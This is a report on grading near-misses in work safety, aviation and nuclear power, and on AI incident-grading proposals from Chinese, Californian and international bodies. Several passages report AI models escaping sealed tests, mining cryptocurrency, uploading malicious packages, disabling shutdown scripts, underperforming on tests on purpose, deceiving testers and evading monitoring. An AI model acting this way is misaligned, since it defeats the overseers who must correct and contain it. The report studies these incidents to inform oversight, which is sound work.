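Lifting the warning would be difficult here too, because tests cannot confirm that retraining has removed a tendency the way they can confirm that a patch works. Officials would therefore have little evidence for declaring the risk gone. Regulators could lower the colour if the measured rate fell from 80% to 30%, but the table would not help them decide by how much, because it does not include how often the harm is likely to occur.

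## How do factories, airlines and nuclear plants grade events that hurt no one?

Over decades, older industries have settled on different methods for ranking dangers that have not hurt anyone. Chinese work safety inspectors compare a workplace with a list of dangerous conditions. Aviation investigators ask what accident was likely and what prevented it. The US nuclear regulator calculates how likely it was that the reactor's core would be damaged.

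### Accidents by their toll, hazards by a list

Chinese work safety officials use the same four level names as the CAC, and they too grade an accident by the harm it did. Under State Council Order 493, in force since June 2007, an accident belongs to the highest level for which it meets any one of these thresholds:

| Level | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more |
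| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to under 100 million |
| Relatively major | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to under 50 million |
| General | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 10 | Under 10 million |

An accident's level determines who investigates it, from a State Council team for the worst accidents to the county government for general ones. If injured workers die within 30 days of the accident, the higher death toll can raise its level, and a higher authority may take over the inquiry.

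The order applies to accidents that injure people or cost money, though governments may also investigate an accident without casualties if it affected society badly enough. The national emergency plan for work safety disasters also covers events that endanger 30 or more lives, as well as those that kill 30. This helps rescuers act early, but the plan assigns no level to a gas leak that disperses before anything ignites it.

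The fault behind the leak, however, may be a "major accident hazard" (重大事故隐患), which inspectors identify without reference to any harm. The second accident level uses the same word for "major", but the two scales are separate. The Work Safety Law requires ministries to write the hazard criteria for their own sectors, and the collection by 普陀区安全生产委员会办公室, the Shanghai district safety office, includes lists for nursing homes, fishing boats and civil aviation.

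Some of the lists are long. An official explanation of the 2023 list for industrial and trading firms counts 64 conditions, and the coal mine list has 81. These examples come from the industrial list and those for chemical plants, metal and non-metal mines and civil explosives:

| Workplace | Condition that counts as a major hazard |
|---|---|
| Steelworks | Standing water in the pit below a furnace during production |
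| Steelworks | A meeting room or changing room in the area over which cranes carry molten metal |
| Food factory | An oven or fryer without an automatic cut-off against overheating |
| Cold store using ammonia | More than nine people working in a quick-freezing room |
| Chemical plant | A specially regulated hazardous process without an emergency shutdown function |
| Metal mine | Only two exits to the surface, less than 30 metres apart |
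| Explosives maker | An expired production licence |

An inspector does not have to estimate how likely an accident is, because the ministry's experts did so when they wrote the list. Water in the pit is enough to count as a listed hazard, because molten metal that falls into it can cause a steam explosion. The industrial list also covers safety equipment that has stopped working, so a factory whose required gas alarm is broken does not meet the standard just because it installed one.

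### The duties and the criminal offence

A company must promptly tell the regulator and its workers' congress about any major hazard and what it is doing to remove it. The regulator records the hazard in a database and supervises the repair. If the site is not safe in the meantime, inspectors must order workers out of the danger area and suspend production or the use of the equipment. The company then needs the regulator's approval to restart.

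If the company ignores the suspension and there is a real danger of an accident, the regulator can have its electricity cut off, normally with 24 hours' notice. Regulators must seek the closure of a company that has a major hazard and incurred three penalties within 180 days, or four within a year. These provisions are still in force, since the amendment of 6 November 2026 changed only a clause on government planning.

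Fines for hazards are much lower than those for accidents. A company that fails to remove a hazard can be fined up to 50,000 yuan. A company responsible for a general accident is fined at least 300,000 yuan, and one responsible for an especially major accident can be fined up to 20 million, or five times that in the gravest cases. For most factories, the threat of a shutdown probably matters more than the hazard fine.

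Since March 2021, some conduct has also been a crime even if no accident follows. Article 134-1 of the Criminal Law carries up to a year in prison for breaking safety rules in any of three ways, provided that this creates a "realistic danger" of heavy casualties or other serious consequences:

- switching off or destroying monitoring, alarm, protective or rescue equipment, or falsifying, hiding or destroying its data;
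- refusing to obey an order to suspend work or remove the danger, where the order was based on a major hazard;
- carrying out highly dangerous work, such as mining or storing hazardous goods, without the required approval.

Having a major hazard is therefore not a crime in itself. A manager commits the second offence by defying an official order. Under a 2022 judicial interpretation, defiance includes pretending that the hazard has gone or bribing an official to avoid the order. The interpretation also extends liability to investors and others who control the company. Courts use the published criteria to identify a major hazard, and in doubtful cases they can use the opinion of a forensic institution or a city-level regulator. They can be lenient towards defendants who help to remove the danger.

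If people die, the penalty for knowingly leaving a major hazard in place and organising work around it can rise to five years in prison, or more in especially grave cases.

The difficult part is proving "realistic danger", because prosecutors have to show that a disaster nearly happened. *轻罪治理实践下危险作业罪的认定*, a legal paper on the offence, suggests looking at which duty the defendant broke and how serious the warning signs were. It cautions courts against using the offence to punish large numbers of minor breaches.

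### Lists need accidents to learn from

The lists work because they draw on many past accidents in which people were hurt. Officials in Zhejiang built their provincial inspection lists after reviewing 16 major accidents from the previous 15 years, 102 relatively major ones from five years and 1,223 general ones since 2022. Xinhua's *China reports decline in workplace accidents in Q1* (2026) shows that new cases are still frequent, with 3,258 accidents in three months even after a 26.7% fall.

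Traffic police rely even more directly on past harm. Under their rules, they can place a stretch of road in the most serious class of accident black spot after six fatal crashes in three years, or after one crash that killed five people if the road contributed to it. They can also add a road on their own judgement, but all the numerical criteria are based on past crashes.

AI has nothing like this record. The known cases are few, and most come from cybersecurity tests, but they would support a few entries on such a list. After the Claude and Kimi K3 cases, one obvious entry would be an internet connection left open in a test environment that should be sealed. The ROME agent's cryptocurrency mining suggests another for training servers that an agent can use without effective limits. An inspector could check for either without predicting what a model might do. The list could also include switching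 off an AI agent's monitoring, since Chinese law already treats the equivalent act in a factory seriously.

A list would be much less useful for a model's own traits, because an inspector cannot see them the way one can see water in a pit. Anthropic measured Claude Mythos 5's tendency to take harmful actions only after building a special exercise. A dangerous capability could go on the list only if somebody chose a test and a pass mark.

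Lists also rank dangers crudely. The explosives list grades an expired licence as a major hazard, the same grade it gives a much more immediate danger of explosion. Lists also omit dangers that nobody foresaw, and adding new entries can take years. The chemical industry has used its "trial" list since 2017, and the emergency ministry did not put a proposed replacement out for comment until August 2025. The explosives regulator moved faster, revising its list after a one-year trial. Even that would be slow for AI, where a developer may release several models in a year.

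### The accident that nearly happened

Aviation has a separate grade for an event that almost became an accident. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, defines the grades in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. An accident involves a death, a serious injury, major damage to the aircraft or its disappearance. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate a "high probability of an accident". ICAO notes that the two differ only in the result. Governments must investigate a serious incident if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kilograms, even if no one on board is hurt.

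ICAO gives examples of "high probability" rather than a numerical threshold. They include a near collision that required an avoiding manoeuvre, a landing attempt on a taxiway, and a fuel shortage so severe that the pilot declares an emergency. For other cases, its guidance has the investigator ask whether the event could credibly have escalated into an accident, and then how many defences remained. The event was a serious incident if few or no defences remained, or if only luck prevented the accident.

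The Civil Aviation Administration of China follows the same idea, dividing aircraft events into accidents, 征候 and general events. 征候 is usually translated as "incident", but it also means a symptom or sign. The administration's 2021 grading method divides airline transport incidents into serious, general and ground incidents, and puts general aviation incidents in a separate class. A serious incident is one with a high probability of an accident, as in ICAO's definition.

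The Chinese method lists qualifying events for each grade, so an investigator usually matches the event to a description instead of estimating a probability. The factory lists are similar, but they identify conditions rather than grade events. The Chinese method matters for AI because a Chinese regulator already uses it to give near-misses official grades based on what they could have become.

### Counting the remaining barriers

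European aviation authorities use a more detailed method, the European Risk Classification Scheme. The European Commission adopted it in 2020, and since 2023 national authorities have had to use it to rate the events that airlines, airports and others report to them. Each grade has a letter and a digit.

The letter stands for the worst likely accident. The grader first decides the type of accident, such as a mid-air collision or an aircraft running off the runway, and then how many people could have died. X means more than 100 possible deaths, S means 20 to 100, M means 2 to 19, and I means one death or comparable harm. E covers lesser injuries and damage, and A means no accident was likely.

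The digit represents how far the event was from that accident. The scheme has eight safety barriers, each with a fixed weight:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| Tactical planning, such as planning the flight | 2 |
| Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 |
| Situational awareness and action by staff | 2 |
| Warning systems and the response to them | 3 |
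| Late recovery from a near-accident | 1 |
| Protections, such as seat belts | 1 |
| Low energy, such as a collision at walking pace | 1 |

The grader decides which barrier stopped the event and which others still stood between it and the accident, then adds up their weights. Barriers that failed or did not apply add no points. The total is at most 18 and converts to a digit from 0 to 9. One or two points give a 1, three or four give a 2, and so on. Zero means no barrier was left and the worst likely accident happened. The letter and digit place the event in a table coloured red, yellow and green.

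A near-miss at San Francisco in July 2017 shows what the method adds. The crew of an Air Canada airliner with 140 people on board lined up at night to land on a taxiway instead of the parallel runway. Four other airliners were waiting on the taxiway to take off, and the aircraft descended to about 60 feet above the ground and flew over two of them before it climbed away. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged, so the event would score zero on every threshold in Order 493.

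Under the European scheme, the letter would be X, since a collision with a line of full airliners could have killed hundreds. If the grader judged that every barrier had failed except late recovery, the total would be 1 and the grade X1, the grade for events that came closest to catastrophe. If a warning system had also alerted the crew, it would add three points, making the total 4 and the grade X2.

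The scheme's weights are fixed expert judgements, so a well-designed warning system gets the same three points as a poor one. Graders can also disagree about whether the crew recovered through skill or luck, and about which accident was "likely" rather than possible. An authority with thousands of reports can tolerate some of these errors, because it mainly uses the grades to see which kinds of event deserve attention. These errors matter more when a single grade determines whether a company must stop work.

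To use the scheme, a grader has to know what the barriers are. AI developers could name some for their field, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, sealed test environments, monitoring, human approval and the defences of other people's systems. When Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package, Anthropic's barriers failed and only PyPI's worked.

But AI barriers are less independent of one another than those in aviation. A pilot's mistake about which runway to use does not disable the collision alarm, whereas a model that wrongly treats its surroundings as simulated may ignore several restrictions because of that one error. A model good at hacking may get past both a sealed environment and its monitoring software. In such cases, adding up the barriers' weights would overstate the remaining protection.

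The worst likely outcome is also harder to estimate for malicious software than for an airliner accident. The number of seats on an airliner gives a rough death toll, but a malicious software package has no such limit and could reach 15 computers or 15 million, depending on who installs it.

### The probability of core damage

A harmless event in 1977 shows why the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to measure near-misses. On 24 September, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes by closing a second valve. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This time the operators took more than two hours to realise, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

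The NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. For each event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. They use a computer model of the plant, built as a branching tree, that shows which safety systems must work after each kind of failure. They calculate the chance of each branch from operating records for pumps, valves and generators, and from estimates of human error.

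Here is a simplified example with made-up numbers. A plant loses its outside electricity supply and needs one of two diesel generators to keep cooling the core. Each generator fails to run 3% of the time. If both fail, there is a 5% chance that the crew will not restore power before the core overheats. The conditional probability is:

0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

Now suppose one generator was already out of service for repairs when the supply failed. The other one started and nothing bad happened. The analysts treat the first generator as certain to fail and leave the second at its usual 3%:

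1 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or about 1 in 670.

They do not set the second generator's chance of failure to zero just because it worked that day, since its success may have been luck. This avoids the error people made when judging near-misses in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, which was to let a good outcome lower the grade.

The generators may also share a weakness, such as contaminated fuel. If one failure in 20 disables both, the probability in the first case rises from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 8,600. Analysts have to include these common causes, or a plant with several backups will look much safer than it is.

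Some faults last for months without causing an event. For these, the analysts calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it was present. An event or fault is a precursor if its probability or increase is at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand (10⁻³). In the made-up example, losing the outside supply would be a precursor with both generators available and a significant precursor with one under repair.

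### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse was also the site of the programme's best-known case. In March 2002, during a refuelling shutdown, workers repairing a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel found a large cavity beside it. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten away more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick remained at the bottom. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, but it had been holding back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

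The lining held, so nobody was hurt and no radiation escaped. To grade the event, the NRC's analysts estimated how likely it was that the lining or a cracked nozzle would have burst during the previous year, and whether the emergency cooling would then have worked. Inspectors had also found problems with the emergency cooling. Debris from a burst could have blocked the screen through which the plant recycles cooling water, and might have damaged the high-pressure pumps.

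The analysts put the added probability of core damage at about 6 × 10⁻³ (1 in 170), six times the cut-off for a significant precursor. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the US limit for core damage in normal operation as 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. The condition at Davis-Besse alone added about 60 times that.

The case also shows the method's main weakness, which is that a precise calculation can still miss the most important failure if the model leaves it out. In late 2001, the NRC suspected that the plant had cracked nozzles and considered ordering it to shut down by the end of the year. The agency instead let the reactor run until 16 February, partly because of a risk estimate that covered cracks but not a hole in the lid. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, later criticised how the NRC had used and documented the estimate.

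Precursor analysis can also be slow. The final analysis for Davis-Besse took about three years because the analysts had to work out how a damaged piece of steel would behave under pressure. A probability calculated that late is useful for learning lessons and deciding which plants to inspect, but the NRC could not have used it to decide whether to shut the reactor down.

AI developers lack most of the knowledge needed for such a calculation. Pumps of similar design have run for decades in many plants, so engineers know roughly how often they fail. A new AI model may behave differently from its predecessor, as the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated exercise shows, and these rates apply only to situations like those tested. Failures with a common cause are also a greater problem for AI, because every copy of a model shares the same weights and may make the same mistake in thousands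 of places at once.

AI also has no agreed equivalent of core damage. Nuclear regulators chose one bad outcome, defined it in physical terms and measured every event against it. Behrens and Özcan find that AI risk management relies on loosely defined conditions, which may lead to loosely defined responses. An AI regulator would need to specify the outcome before anyone could calculate the probability of reaching it.

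### A nuclear scale with a ceiling

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to help officials tell the public how serious an event is. Rating an event does not require calculating the probability of core damage. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events that have no safety significance. Level 1 is an anomaly, level 2 is an incident, level 3 is a serious incident, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated level 7.

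A grader considers harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside the plant, and loss of "defence in depth", the successive layers of protection against an accident. The event gets the highest of the three ratings. An event that did no damage can still be rated for lost protection, based on how many safety layers remained and how bad the consequences would have been if those had failed too.

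An event that only weakened the defences can be rated at most level 3 if the worst potential accident was at level 5 or above, level 2 if it was at level 3 or 4, and level 1 if it was lower. Within these limits, graders can add a level for aggravating factors, such as a poor safety culture or a fault that affects several systems at once. Davis-Besse's damaged lid received a 3, the highest rating available for an event of this kind.

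The ceiling applies to lost protection, and an event that hurts nobody can be rated higher if it wrecks the plant. Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because the accident severely damaged the reactor core, although studies have found no clear health effects from the small amount of radiation that escaped.

China's 2022 nuclear safety guide, which appears in the Shanghai collection, uses a related method. It grades an emergency by the state of three physical barriers: the casing around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and the containment building. The operator declares a plant emergency if either of the first two is lost or threatened, and a site emergency if any two of the three are. The highest level, an off-site emergency, applies when two are lost and the third is lost or threatened. An operator can therefore raise the alarm before any radiation reaches the public.

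The international scale covers both near-misses and disasters but caps near-misses at level 3, so a near-miss can be rated serious but never as high as a nuclear accident. The cap also hides differences among the worst near-misses. A plant that came within minutes of a meltdown and one that had months to spare could both be rated level 3, while the precursor programme might give them very different probabilities of a meltdown.

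This method needs less data than the precursor programme, but like the European aviation scheme, it requires graders to know which layers of protection remained and how bad the accident could have been. After an incident such as Kimi K3's escape, investigators can often tell from logs which layers remained. To judge how bad the accident could have been, a nuclear grader starts from the amount of radioactive material in the plant, which the operator knows, but an AI grader would have to start from what the model can do and who can use it. Developers are still learning how to measure both.

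## Which forward-looking gradings have been proposed for AI?

Several organisations have proposed ways to grade AI dangers before they cause harm. Depending on the proposal, the grade applies to an application (such as a hospital's chatbot), a model (which can run thousands of applications) or an event (such as Kimi K3's escape from a British test). This difference matters because a regulator who learns of a new danger needs to grade that discovery, and a scale built for applications may not cover it.

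### Five risk levels for applications

On 15 September 2025, TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, and its secretariat issued the emergency guide for generative AI. Both include a severity scale, but the guide's four levels depend mainly on harm already done, while the framework's levels depend on how risky the AI is.

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. A grader considers three factors:

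- the application scenario, meaning what the AI is for and where it works;
- the level of intelligence, meaning roughly how capable and independent the AI is;
- the scale of the application, such as how many people use it.

All three factors can be rated before any accident happens. An AI system that helps run a city's power supply could rate high on all of them on its first day, while a small shop's chatbot would probably stay low no matter how many mistakes it made.

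The framework is guidance, and its grading is a starting point for other rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe the system as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic" and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Health and transport officials could therefore weigh the same factors differently. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. According to SESEC, the planned title refers to classifying and grading AI applications, which confirms that the levels are meant for applications.

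A scale for applications handles new discoveries poorly. The Hangzhou retailer's chatbot had the same purpose, intelligence and number of users before and after the engineer found the open database, so its risk level would not have changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have a single level, because it is open-weight and has no single application. A shop might use it to answer emails and a power company to manage its network, and the two uses would get different levels. Moonshot's hacking test could affect the grade only through the level of intelligence. Moonshot's filtering of the training data would probably have made no difference to the grade, since it left the model's general coding skill in place.

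The names could also cause confusion because, in English, the four upper risk levels are named much like the four incident levels, and "major" appears on both scales. But an application could carry a major risk for years without having an incident.

### What version 3.0 changed

TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work, and the drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre.

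TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three grading factors, includes an appendix on grading principles, and states that responses should match the level of risk. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央广网, describes matching responses to risk as one of the main changes from earlier versions.

TC260's list of risks is now much closer to the cases of 2026. Its category "behaviour deviating from expectations" includes models that obtain system privileges without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The box names no developer, but the last example closely resembles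 what OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's testers found.

A separate section on cyberattacks includes an entry on agents that form the intention to attack while pursuing a legitimate task, which in severe cases could cause large cybersecurity incidents without warning. TC260 has therefore named latent misalignment and dangerous capabilities as risks in an official document. But as with the incident standard's categories, a grader must still work out how serious a particular case is.

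Version 3.0 is not binding either. In an interview republished in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Wen also pointed out that the framework now lists the risks of AI agents separately, because what an agent does online can affect the physical world.

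How often assessors regrade an application will matter as much as the factors they use. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told 央广网 that the tests should change with the technology, and that companies' own assessments should be combined with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. If assessors regraded an application after every new finding about its underlying model, its level could change within days, whereas under an annual review the change might take most of a year.

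### Yellow and red lines for models

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a scheme for grading models. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework covers catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an example for developers to adopt, so it has less official standing than TC260's framework.

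The paper sets two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning. As a model approaches it, the developer should add protections and oversight before going further. The red line marks a risk that the paper treats as unacceptable, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release. The lines divide models into three groups, each with its own precautions.

An evaluator places a model by analysing its deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The deployment environment is where the model works and what it can reach. The threat source is whoever or whatever would cause the harm, such as a criminal, a careless user or the model itself. The enabling capability is the skill that would make the harm possible. A model with great hacking skill poses less danger on a sealed computer with ten vetted users than as a free download.

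One of the red lines for biological risk is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and LAB-Bench, which measures how well a model handles practical research tasks. If the threat source were an extremist with a little scientific training and the deployment environment were a public chatbot, the evaluator would use both tests to judge whether the chatbot could supply the knowledge and practical advice that this person lacks.

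The tests score a model's answers but don't directly measure the change in the world that the line describes. A model could answer most of the questions correctly and still give an extremist little that a textbook would not. Zhang and colleagues recommend human uplift studies, which compare how well people do with a model and with other tools already available to them. This comes closer to measuring a lowered barrier, but it needs volunteers and time, while a developer can run a question set in an afternoon.

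In July 2025 the laboratory graded recent models against its red and yellow lines. None crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyber offence, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those models are now well over a year old, and the hacking results from Moonshot and AISI suggest that a new round of tests would produce quite different grades.

Under such a scheme, Moonshot's test result could have received a grade before the company published any weights. The deployment environment would have counted heavily, because Moonshot planned an open release. But the grade would describe the model as a whole, so if an engineer later found a fault in one company's installation of K3.1 Pro, the model's position relative to the lines would not change.

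### Frontier safety policies in the emergency system

Zhang and colleagues propose adding model grades of this kind to China's emergency system. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, and TC260's emergency guide for generative AI follows the same division. They would use frontier safety policies for the first two phases, prevention and monitoring.

During prevention, a developer would write down several thresholds of dangerous capability and the precautions it would take at each, so that nobody has to invent them during a crisis. During monitoring, it would test its models regularly to see whether they are approaching a threshold. The paper compares these tests to China's earthquake monitoring, which gives warning before the worst shaking arrives.

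They also propose a way to make this compulsory. Providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must already register with the authorities and pass a security assessment before release. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, specifies documents for them to keep and 31 risks to test for. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to those documents and catastrophic-risk tests to the assessment. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer plans for models it has not yet built.

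In a February 2024 draft of the same standard, TC260 told providers to pay attention to long-term risks and mentioned AI systems that copy themselves, write malware or help to make biological or chemical weapons. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, pledged in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Three Chinese companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but according to Zhang and colleagues none of them had done so. Eight of the 20 signatories worldwide had also failed to publish one.

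The EU has gone further and turned such policies into formal tiers. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show compliance with the AI Act, commits them to defining "systemic risk tiers" by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond their current models' capabilities, and developers must estimate when they might pass the highest one. An EU official could therefore learn that a model has moved up a tier even if no incident has occurred.

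The Chinese proposal leaves open who would set the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that regulators could let each developer choose its own, as California does, or could require particular precautions at thresholds the state sets. If developers choose, their tiers will not be comparable. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra follows its own definition, and another company might rate the same model one level lower. Developers can also revise their policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

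The paper also does not connect the thresholds to the four incident levels. Crossing a threshold would trigger precautions, but the paper does not specify whether it would count as an incident, or whether a higher threshold would correspond to a higher level. It does not match thresholds to the colours that officials use for warnings either, although the tests would belong to the warning phase. If Moonshot had told the CAC that K3.1 Pro had crossed its second threshold for hacking, the official who received the message would still have had to decide whether to issue a yellow warning, an orange one or none.

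The paper uses "emergency" to mean a catastrophe with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. This suits its intended thresholds but leaves smaller dangers to the existing rules. Near-misses have only a modest role. The paper recommends regular exercises that simulate past near-misses as part of the recovery phase, but it proposes no way to rank near-misses.

### Deception as a reportable incident in California

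California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Most of the listed types of incident require actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The law treats an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

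*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares EU and Californian rules and identifies only one current trigger that does not require confirmed harm: a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that secretly disabled its own monitoring could qualify even if it did nothing else. The paper treats the EU's category for breaches of fundamental rights as a partial exception.

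The statute also requires that the deception happen outside an evaluation designed to produce it and that it show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Excluding such evaluations means developers don't have to report every experiment in which researchers try to make a model lie. But it also leaves out of the reporting requirement many of the situations in which developers are most likely to discover that a model is deceptive.

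Few of the dangers found in 2026 would meet this criterion. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of its four cases. GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations targeted other people's software, not OpenAI's controls. The closest match is a behaviour in TC260's latest framework, in which a model hides its abilities from its testers. If a model deliberately failed a routine hacking test to avoid restrictions, its developer might have to report the result, because the test would not have been designed to elicit deception.

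SB 53 does not rank incidents by severity, only as reportable or not. However, it sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This deadline works as a rough upper level based on what may happen next. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Any event that weakens the safety case

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, proposes a broader definition in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Developers would have to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model to the public. This is a version of the safety case used in other dangerous industries, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim" in that argument.

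At the top of the argument, a developer might claim that its model does not pose an unacceptable cyber threat. Below that, it would make narrower claims, for instance that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting. Test results would support each narrower claim. If researchers later found that such people could break into systems with the model's help, that finding would weaken the claim and count as an incident for the developer, even if nobody had attacked anything.

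Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after the discovery. The agency could examine the model, look for the cause and coordinate an emergency response. It could also order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, not just the one that reported. The proposal draws on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where regulators also collect reports of near-misses.

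The definition is flexible because each developer states in advance which findings would raise concern, so a regulator does not need a list of every possible danger. A new behaviour qualifies if it contradicts something the developer relied on. The definition could cover all the main kinds of danger found in 2026. An unexpected hacking score weakens a claim about capability, an escape weakens a claim about containment, and a pattern of reckless behaviour weakens a claim that the model respects the limits of its task.

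However, whether a discovery is an incident depends on what the developer claimed in its case. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI reported that the model had succeeded against AISI's hardest simulated network. This result would have been an incident if OpenAI's case had claimed that the model could not break into well-defended networks. But OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so an honest case would have relied on safeguards and security controls, and the result would not have contradicted those claims. A developer that had underestimated the same model would have had an incident to report, so this definition reflects how unexpected a discovery is as much as how dangerous it is.

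Moonshot found K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release, when there would have been no finished case for the finding to weaken. Ortega would expect a developer to deal with such a finding in the case itself. The proposal covers only models that are already public, although Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. That extension would make a considerable difference, because several of the 2026 near-misses took place in developers' own tests or training.

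Ortega does not sort incidents by severity, but one could add levels based on which claim has weakened and by how much. A failed filter backed up by three other safeguards would rank low, and evidence that overturned the argument's main claim would rank high. This would resemble how nuclear and aviation graders count the remaining layers of protection, with the advantage that the developer has already written them down.

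### Eight criteria and ten test incidents

Gomez and colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society designed a framework in early 2026 for deciding when an AI incident calls for an international response. Its three outcomes are "escalate", meaning governments need to coordinate, "alert", meaning they should share information or offer support, and "discard", meaning no international response is necessary. A discarded incident may still be serious for the country where it happened.

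An assessor applies eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, apply?
3. Did the incident involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate immediately.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
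5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near-miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The immediate triggers in the third criterion do not depend on confirmed harm. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. They argue for early escalation when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may learn that somebody has stolen its model but not what the thief does with it. Gomez and Machado warn that if governments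 wait for proof of harm in such cases, the chance to intervene may have passed.

The fourth criterion would help when criminals use one model against hundreds of hospitals, which under the Chinese method could produce hundreds of general incidents. An assessor could group the attacks because they shared a root cause, the same capability, then judge the combined harm. European financial rules already require banks to combine related computer incidents in this way.

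To test the framework, the team worked through ten cases and recorded which criterion decided each one. They also varied the details to find where the outcome would change.

| Test incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use an AI coding tool for espionage | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Users of the Grok chatbot make sexual deepfakes on a massive scale | Escalate | Combined severity |
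| An AI agent platform, Moltbook, leaves its database open | Alert | Near-miss |
| Chatbot conversations harm users' mental health | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| An army reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
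| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police to a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard | AI not part of the cause |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible damage |
| Russian-linked websites plant disinformation in chatbots' training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversible damage |

The Moltbook case closely resembles that of the Hangzhou retailer. Security researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let programs use an account. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but the potential harm was level 4 or 5. The near-miss criterion therefore produced an alert, whereas a method based only on actual harm would have recorded a minor leak.

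### Where the escalation framework failed

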